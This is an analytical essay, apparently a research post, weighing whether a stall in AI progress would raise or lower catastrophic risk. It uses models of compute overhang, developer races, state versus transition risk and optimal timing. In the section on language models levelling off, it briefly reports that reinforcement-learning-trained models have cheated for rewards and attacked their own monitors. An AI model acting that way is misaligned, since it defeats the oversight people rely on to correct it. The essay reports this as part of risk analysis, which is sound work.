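How much compute builds up depends on whether chipmakers still have customers. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that a pause would reduce investment in chips, algorithms and supporting infrastructure at the same time, and that several of these take years to rebuild. Some commenters replied that the chipmaker Nvidia also sells to gamers, and that people would keep using existing models.

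AI has since become a much larger part of the chip market. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI will take most of the world's memory chip production in 2026. Demand from gamers could no longer make up for a collapse in AI demand, but demand from users of existing models might. If falling prices led people to use AI much more, chipmakers would have good reason to keep expanding even though the models had stopped improving.

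The table applies this to the causes of a stall. It lists data shortages separately from shortages of chips or power because developers can keep accumulating chips while they are short of data. The entries are inferences from what would continue during each kind of stall.

| Cause | Compute during the stall | What ends the stall | Compute overhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical ceiling | Keeps growing if customers pay for it | A new method | Potentially large |
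| Shortage of data | Keeps growing if customers pay for it | New data, or a method that needs less | Potentially large |
| Shortage of chips or power | Grows slowly, and developers use all of it | New factories or power stations | Small |
| Collapse of funding | Flat or falling | Investors return | Small |
| Deliberate pacing | Keeps growing unless the rule limits chips | The agreement ends or someone breaks it | Potentially large |

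A funding collapse could still leave better algorithms behind, and investors might return all at once. But developers would first have to order chips and build data centres, which would give outsiders some warning. If a technical ceiling caused the plateau, a developer could start using a new method on its existing chips without outsiders noticing.

An agreement to pace development becomes easier to break as the overhang grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that halts while a follower six months behind secretly continues. A follower that breaks the agreement at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. If compute doubles every six months, a follower that waits two years would need only 5.74 months, which leaves the leader much less time to discover the breach and respond. These figures are illustrative, but the problem would arise in any pause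 that let compute keep growing. Limiting new chips as well as new models would reduce it.

### Whether a fast recovery is more dangerous

An overhang does not necessarily cancel the benefit of a stall. Suppose developers would normally take *T* months to get from today's models to dangerous ones. A stall of *D* months comes first, and an overhang then makes progress *s* times as fast. Alignment researchers gain *D* months with today's models, but the time they have with the more advanced ones shrinks from *T* to *T*/*s*. They lose

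*T*(1 − 1/*s*)

months with those models. If the stall lasts 36 months, the normal path takes 24 and the overhang triples the speed, researchers gain 36 months and lose 16. The stall still leaves them better off unless a month with the advanced models is worth more than 36/16 = 2.25 months with today's.

It could be worth more than that if findings about today's models did not apply to models built with the new method. Researchers would then have only eight months with the systems they most needed to understand.

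By contrast, Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a scenario in which a fast recovery can make a catastrophe less likely. It distinguishes state risk, which builds up for as long as a dangerous model exists, from transition risk, which comes from moving to a stronger one. In the scenario, developers go from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start lowers that chance by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety researchers learn nothing. The early models are fairly safe to live with for an extra year, and the extra compute then lets developers move through the more dangerous levels faster. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the world spends it with a more dangerous model.

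The result depends on the assumption that a step to a stronger model is equally risky at any speed. To see what happens otherwise, let *v* be the speed of progress and suppose that transition risk per month is proportional to *v*^*m*. Developers cover a fixed stretch in a time proportional to 1/*v*, so the total transition risk is proportional to

*v*^*m* × 1/*v* = *v*^(*m* − 1)

If *m* is 1, as Gan assumes, speed makes no difference to transition risk. If *m* is 2, tripling the speed triples the risk. Nobody has measured *m*, but it is probably above 1, because developers need time to test each model and fix its faults before they use it to build the next. Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk in that case, and notes that the AI Futures Project has warned of very fast progress after an international agreement ends.

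### If only language models level off

If language models plateau, progress might resume with a completely different kind of system. Some alignment researchers who expect such a plateau therefore argue that it would not be reassuring. The fear of losing control of AI is much older than language models, and the arguments for it do not depend on them. AI research also changes almost beyond recognition every ten or twenty years, which is enough time to invent, refine and scale up a new approach.

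Some people take the human brain as proof that another approach to AI is possible. Humans learn many skills from far less data than language models need, and by some estimates a brain does fewer calculations per second than one good graphics chip. If those estimates are right, the world already has far more than enough hardware for a brain-like system and lacks only the right algorithm. This surplus of hardware, or overhang, would be enormous even if no one built another chip during the plateau.

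A more brain-like AI system might be harder to control than a language model. Language models first learn to predict human text, but a more brain-like system might depend on reinforcement learning from the start and reason in a form that people can't read. Limits on large training runs could even lead to such a system sooner, if researchers who could no longer build bigger language models turned to new algorithms instead.

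The best reply is that language models did not level off in 2025 and 2026, and they acquired abilities that many people thought would need a new kind of system. They work as agents for long periods, and a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The line between language models and their possible successors has also blurred. In 2023, sceptics could describe reinforcement learning as an optional last step in training a language model, but it has since become a major source of progress. Developers have so far added new methods to language models instead of replacing them.

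According to Second Thoughts, this will probably continue, and the current leaders are at least as likely to adopt a new approach as to be overtaken by a start-up using it. If they do adopt it, their current safety teams and outside evaluators would probably see the new system early.

This reply is strong evidence against the prediction that language models will soon level off, but it doesn't show that we would be safe if they did. The shift to reinforcement learning has already produced some of the problems sceptics feared, including models that cheat for rewards and attack their own monitors. Existing models already speed up AI research, so they would also help to find their successor. If language models stalled, people should therefore worry less about the next few months, but not much less about the next ten years.

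### A race between equals

A new method could set off a race among developers who had caught up with one another during the plateau. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

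A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, teams don't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the result depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. If the best team chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the best team win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It has no reason to cut its precautions as long as

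*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The best team therefore chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is the capability gap and *e* is the enmity between teams, or complete safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity. With an enmity of 0.5, a gap of 0.4 leads to a 20 per cent chance of disaster, but a gap of 0.05 leads to a 90 per cent chance. A stall that shrinks the gap would leave the leader much less room for caution.

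Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk when teams know only their own capability, and when they don't know any team's capability. The table shows the results for *μ* = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
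| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The percentages show the direction of each effect, but they are not forecasts. More teams and more hostility between them raise the risk, and the race is safest when nobody knows who is ahead. A long stall would let more teams reach the frontier, and public tests would show how close they were, so under this model the race that followed would be very dangerous.

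Later work supports the finding about the number of teams. According to *To regulate or not* (2019), a larger group is more likely to include at least one team that ignores safety and wins the race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, 2026) find that dividing the same resources among more firms leads them to spend more on speed and less on safety. They also find that giving each firm more resources, as an overhang would, always speeds up progress but can raise or lower the risk, depending on market size.

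### When the race is less dangerous

Two developers with equally good language models may not be equally good at whatever comes next. If the new method is very different, it may be unclear who is ahead, which is the safest case in the table. Differences in compute could also separate the developers again. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as many chips as China, which could let it pull ahead quickly once both countries knew the method.

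Adding teams can lower the risk if capability matters much more to winning than skimping on safety does, and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. With *μ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the average risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. This exception would probably not apply if a stall had left the teams close in capability, because skimping slightly on safety could then decide the winner.

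A more important limitation is that teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety only once. Real developers can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. The firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high they can restrain themselves without government enforcement, even if they are equally capable. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, so each firm's expectations about the other matter.

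Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. This reverses the 2013 result, in which ignorance was safest. Openness is dangerous if teams learn only how much safety they must give up to win, but it helps if they can see that a rival has slowed down and do the same.

In this second model, a stall helps by giving safety research time to get ahead of capability. The firms could then race for a while without danger and slow down when they reached the limit of what they knew how to control. But if the safety research done during the plateau did not apply to the new method, they could reach that limit much sooner than they expected.

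Rivals that are bunched together also have less time to react if one of them breaks an agreement. In Gan's scenario for a secret advance, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring that follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little evidence about how people behave in such races. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. The researchers had expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between maximums of 60 and 90 per cent. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had chosen it. They also tended to choose it more often when they were behind, though that effect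 was statistically weaker.

The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, and behavior in a game with small stakes is a poor guide to how a company's board would act. Still, the results suggest that the most dangerous moment might come just after a stall, when one developer has found the new method and its former equals suddenly see themselves falling behind.

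## Weighing the effects against each other

A plateau would raise some catastrophic risks and lower others. To estimate the net effect, we need to separate the risk of staying at current capabilities from the risk of developing more advanced ones.

This is the difference between state risk and transition risk. The danger that someone uses today's models to start an epidemic is a state risk, while the move to a world with AI far more capable than people carries a transition risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he called transition risk "step risk" (Binder 2021, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*).

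A stall prolongs the state risk and postpones the transition risk. If it changed nothing else, it would raise the total risk, because the same transition would still lie ahead. It can lower the total risk if the wait makes the transition safer, if the transition never comes, or if misuse is less likely during the stall than it would have been with continued progress.

### A ten-year example

The hazard rate *h*(*t*) is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that none has happened yet. The chance of a catastrophe over a whole period is

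*P* = 1 − exp(−∫*h*(*t*) d*t*)

The integral adds up the hazard over time. In an example from Gan, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11 per cent. Cumulative hazards, unlike probabilities, can simply be added. A one-off danger with probability *T* adds −ln(1 − *T*) to the total.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that over the next ten years continued progress would bring a 10 per cent transition risk and a misuse risk of 0.5 per cent a year. Now suppose the frontier instead stalls for the first five years. Strong models spread, and misuse risk doubles to 1 per cent a year until progress resumes, then falls back to 0.5 per cent. The transition still happens within the ten years.

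| Path | Hazard from misuse | Hazard from the transition | Total hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued progress | 0.050 | 0.105 | 0.155 | 14.4% |
| Stall, transition risk falls to 7% | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.148 | 13.7% |
| Stall, transition risk rises to 12% | 0.075 | 0.128 | 0.203 | 18.4% |
| Stall with no restart | 0.101 | 0 | 0.101 | 9.6% |

The stall breaks even at the transition risk *T*′ for which

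(1 − *T*′) × 0.99⁵ × 0.995⁵ = 0.9 × 0.995¹⁰

This gives *T*′ ≈ 7.7 per cent. To offset the extra misuse, safety work has to remove almost a quarter of the transition risk over five years, or about 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year.

The path with no restart looks best partly because the example ends after ten years. If progress resumed on the last day with the transition risk still at 10 per cent, the total risk would rise from 9.6 to 18.6 per cent. If progress never resumed, misuse risk would keep accumulating at 1 per cent a year. After about 21 years, the total risk from a permanent stall would equal that from continued progress, at 19 per cent, and would then exceed it.

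### Why standing still can be dangerous

Economists have studied what happens if technology stops advancing for good. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider catastrophes that kill everyone or permanently ruin human welfare. Their simplest model assumes that the yearly hazard *δ* depends only on the level of technology, *A*. If *v* is the speed of progress, the time spent at each level is proportional to 1/*v*, and the total risk over all future time is

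*X* = ∫ (*δ*(*A*)/*v*) d*A*

The chance of surviving in the long run is e^(−*X*), where *X* is the hazard rate added up over all time. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level of technology, so it can't raise *X*, even if it brings more dangerous technology sooner. But if progress stops for good at a level where the hazard is above zero, a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare this to repeatedly going back to 1924. The world may have been safer then, but we would have to get through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century each time, and eventually one would go wrong.

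A temporary stall is much less serious. In this model, *D* years at level *A* add *δ*(*A*) × *D* to the total and change nothing else. One of the paper's numerical examples covers the opposite case, skipping ten years ahead. When the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and rising, this raises the chance of long-run survival by only about 0.7 percentage points, from roughly 65 per cent.

None of this explains why advanced technology should ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that safety is a luxury. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they're willing to give up more for safety. The hazard could therefore rise and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last. In a newer version of their paper (2025), they criticise models in which stagnation is perfectly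 safe, and find that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may be high.

The newsletter essay *AI acceleration* cites this work to support speeding up AI. It argues that if developing safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to AI risks. Going faster does reduce state risk, but it doesn't avoid any danger that comes from the steps themselves, because all ten must still be taken.

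Conference slides by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) list the beliefs that would make faster AI progress the safer choice:

- AI will soon speed up technology across the board.
- The hazard comes mainly from technology that already exists, or grows not much faster than in proportion to the speed of progress.
- Policymakers will strike the best balance between consumption and safety.

A frontier plateau doesn't fit the first belief very well, because other technology would keep advancing. Companies could still build better DNA screening and vaccines while language models stood still. The paper itself includes a case in which safety measures improve with the calendar and not with technology:

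*δ* = *A*/(1 + *t*)²

If technology stands still at *A* = 1, the total hazard is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 per cent. If technology grows with the square root of 1 + *t*, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 per cent. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. These hazards are unrealistically high, but they show that faster growth raises risk instead of lowering it when safety depends on years of work and not on better technology. Alignment research is somewhere in between, since researchers need time but also benefit from stronger models.

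The second belief concerns transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that complete stagnation is the safest path if only new developments are dangerous. If a society keeps advancing, the effect of speed again depends on how much riskier fast steps are than slow ones, but good policy can make speed less dangerous. For example, a city that monitors its wastewater for new diseases protects itself against every virology experiment under way, however many there are, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

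The third belief is the hardest to accept. The authors acknowledge that acceleration may raise risk if policy is bad enough for long enough, and they cite work by Shulman and Thornley arguing that real policy is far from optimal. The mostly voluntary measures of 2026 support that view. The authors also say their results are not an argument against strict regulation, because stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth lowers risk in their model.

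Whether stagnation is dangerous within any period we care about depends on the annual risk at the level where progress stops. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objects that we may now be at the foot of a "risk mountain". If risk is low today and the peak ahead is very high, stagnation might be better than advancing further. If a permanent stall carried a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, it would take 105 years to accumulate as much risk as a single transition with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. At 1 per cent a year, it would take less than 11 years.

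### Plateaus as survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in *AI Survival Stories* that a permanent plateau is one of the few ways humanity might survive AI. They start from two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if AI systems do, they will destroy humanity. If we survive, at least one premise must be false.

They describe four ways this could happen. In a technical plateau, the science is too hard. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the other two, AI does become extremely powerful, but either its goals keep it from destroying us (alignment) or people reliably detect and disable the systems that would (oversight).

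Disaster happens only if all four barriers fail. Suppose each has a 50 per cent chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed. The chance of disaster is then 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. If we knew that there would be no lasting technical plateau, it would double to 12.5 per cent.

Cappelen and colleagues are thinking about the next few thousand years, so a five-year stall would not count as a technical plateau. It could still give researchers time to improve the other layers. If they cut the failure rates of alignment and oversight from 50 to 40 per cent each, the 12.5 per cent would fall to 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 8 per cent.

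The authors doubt that a technical plateau will save us. Recent progress and the money and talent going into AI suggest that development will continue, and AI that improves AI could speed it up. They also argue that systems of roughly human-level intelligence could threaten humanity, so a plateau would have to come before AI reaches that level. A cultural plateau would require the whole world to agree on a ban, even though each country would have reasons to want advanced AI. An unplanned stall requires no such agreement while it lasts, but it gives nobody the means to stop development once it ends.

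### When waiting is worth it

Binder's model gives a simple rule for how long to wait. Let *p* be the transition risk, *r* the share of it that safety work removes each year, and *λ* the yearly background risk that a safe superintelligence would end. Waiting lowers the total risk as long as

*rp*/(1 − *p*) > *λ*

If *r* is 10 per cent and *λ* is 0.1 per cent, it is worth waiting until the transition risk falls to about 1 per cent. If *λ* is 1 per cent, it is worth waiting only until the transition risk falls to about 9 per cent. The more dangerous it is to wait, the larger the transition risk worth accepting.

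Binder counts the whole background risk because a safe superintelligence would protect people from other threats. In the ten-year example, misuse continues after the transition, so only the increase in misuse risk during the stall counts against waiting. If a safe transition ended misuse, the full 1 per cent risk in each extra year would count against waiting, and the break-even point would fall from 7.7 to 5.4 per cent.

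The rule also shows how safety research could backfire. A government that fears for its own survival has a higher *λ* than humanity as a whole, so it will accept a more dangerous transition. If researchers published a technique that lowered the transition risk from 15 to 8 per cent, a threatened government might go ahead at once, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was 1 per cent. During a long plateau, researchers could develop many such techniques, and more governments could get close enough to the frontier to use them.

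Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, looks at timing from the point of view of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

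(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so even a 97 per cent risk is just worth taking if the only alternative is never to launch.

People can also wait for the risk to fall, and Bostrom's basic formula weighs that gain against the deaths that occur in the meantime. If safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, the best choice under the formula is to launch at once when the risk is below about 19 per cent, and to wait a little over nine years when it is 50 per cent.

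Bostrom accepts so much risk because he counts ordinary deaths from disease and old age, which he models at 2.5 per cent a year. His paper therefore answers a different question from whether a plateau would make a catastrophe more likely. When he posted it online, he noted that he had planned to analyse how to minimise existential risk too, but had left that for future work. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of his book, in 2014 he judged the risks that build up while the world waits for advanced AI (state risks) to be low compared with the risk of the transition itself (step risk). If the only aim is to avoid catastrophe, that judgement favours waiting.

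In his 2026 paper, Bostrom says that for many settings of his model it is best to move quickly towards AGI, then pause briefly before full deployment. He also says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nonetheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent.

Bostrom favors pausing late because he thinks researchers learn most from the actual system, and until it exists they can only study its predecessors. Once it exists, he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. If he's right, a five-year stall at today's level would come too early to be most useful. But Amodei thinks today's models are already good subjects for alignment research, which suggests that an early stall would be more useful than Bostrom assumes.

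A late stall could also be far more dangerous. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan divides the hazard equally between state and transition risk. At the beginning of the 18-month scenario, having the current model in the world carries a hazard of about 0.002 a month. Just before the end, at full speed, that hazard is about 0.6 a month, or a 45 per cent chance of catastrophe in a single month. A stall at that point would be disastrous unless people could shut the system down or make it safe very quickly.

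Bostrom's late pause avoids much of this danger because it comes before deployment, while developers can still test the system in a closed environment. In an unplanned plateau, companies would have a strong incentive to sell the best model they had. A late plateau would therefore help mainly if developers kept the most dangerous systems contained, even though no better ones were coming.

Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire, but several of them arise only if someone orders the pause. If progress stalls for technical reasons, companies have no rule to break in secret, and governments don't need a surveillance system to enforce one. Other problems on his list apply to any stall, including longer exposure to existing AI and a compute overhang.

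### What would change the answer

The ten-year example assumes that misuse risk doubles during the stall. That may well be too pessimistic, because a stall also keeps criminals from getting stronger models and gives defenders a fixed set of capabilities to defend against. The table shows how far the break-even point moves when one assumption changes.

| Change to the example | The stall helps if transition risk ends up below |
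|---|---|
| None | 7.7% |
| The stall lasts two years | 9.1% |
| The stall lasts eight years | 6.3% |
| Yearly misuse risk falls to 0.1% during the stall | 11.8% |
| Yearly misuse risk stays at 0.5% | 10% |
| Yearly misuse risk rises to 2% | 2.9% |

The level of the plateau has the largest effect. If capability plateaus before models can help small groups cause mass death, misuse risk might be only 0.1 per cent a year, and the plateau would be worthwhile even if it made the transition somewhat more dangerous. If capability plateaus after that point and defences are poor, misuse risk might be 2 per cent a year, and researchers would have to remove more than two-thirds of the transition risk to offset it.

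A stall can last too long. To cut transition risk from 10 to 7 per cent in five years, safety research has to remove about 7 per cent of the remaining risk each year. At that pace, total risk would be lowest after a stall of about six years, because each further year would add more misuse risk than the transition risk it removed. In practice the best length could be shorter, since researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first.

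The cause of the plateau affects both its benefits and its risks. A technical ceiling would leave safety teams with money and models to study, but it could also create a large compute overhang. If research lowered the transition risk to 7 per cent and an abrupt recovery then raised it by a tenth, the risk would return to 7.7 per cent, cancelling the whole benefit.

A worldwide chip shortage would be more favourable because it would slow the spread of strong models and leave little spare compute. If misuse risk rose only to 0.75 per cent a year, the break-even point would be 8.9 per cent. A funding collapse might slow the spread just as much, but it would also cut safety research. If that cut meant the transition risk fell only to 9.5 per cent, the stall would raise total risk to 15 per cent.

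The more dangerous someone expects the transition to be, the smaller the share of that risk a stall must remove to lower overall risk. The next table keeps the misuse figures from the original example and changes only the transition risk under continued progress. The estimates, from Gan's paper, cover different periods and outcomes, so they are only rough guides.

| Transition risk with continued progress | Who gives a similar figure | Break-even point | Share of the risk that research must remove |
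|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Lower median in surveys of AI researchers | 2.6% | About half |
| 10% | Higher median in those surveys | 7.7% | 23% |
| 25% | The forecasting group Samotsvety | 23.1% | 8% |
| 75% | The AI Futures Project, at full speed | 74.4% | 1% |

If the transition risk is 2.5 per cent or less, a five-year stall could not lower total risk, even if it made the transition perfectly safe. At 75 per cent, almost any progress in safety research during the stall would be enough for it to lower total risk.

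### Where the main positions differ

The AI Futures Project's figures strongly favour waiting. It estimates that strict limits on each company's risk would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. Gan models these limits as a 12-month pause at the start of the scenario. The wait adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, while a year of safety research cuts the rest of the hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. Gan chose the pace of research to produce the 40 per cent, so the calculation works out what the forecasters' judgement implies without testing it. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

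The table groups the main positions by what each implies about a plateau. Most of these writers were discussing deliberate slowdowns or growth in general, so the last column is an inference.

| Position | Danger of waiting | Effect of waiting on the transition | Implied view of a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Low at first | Much safer, but only after many years | Helps, and more if it is long |
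| Amodei | Rises if China catches up | Much safer within a year or two | Helps if American developers keep their lead |
| Bostrom in 2026 | High, because people keep dying of ordinary causes | Safer, especially once AGI exists | Helps mainly if it is late and short |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | High if dangerous technology already exists | Little or none | Usually harms, if policy is good |
| Leicht | Depends on how widely people use AI | Could become more dangerous if governments waste the time | Could harm |

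Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much safety research can achieve in two years, but the answer barely affects whether a stall would help. Even if Lifland is right that two years of research can't make the risk very low, that research could easily reduce it by the few percentage points needed to offset the risk of waiting. The disagreement with Trammell and Aschenbrenner matters more, because it is about whether most of the danger lies in existing technology or in the next advance.

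Experience won't settle that question soon. The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 killed few people, if any, but even if the yearly risk of catastrophe were 1 per cent, 99 years out of 100 would pass without one. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly risk was below 1 per cent. Tests of what novices can do with a model, and of how AI agents behave when they can escape control, could narrow the range much sooner.
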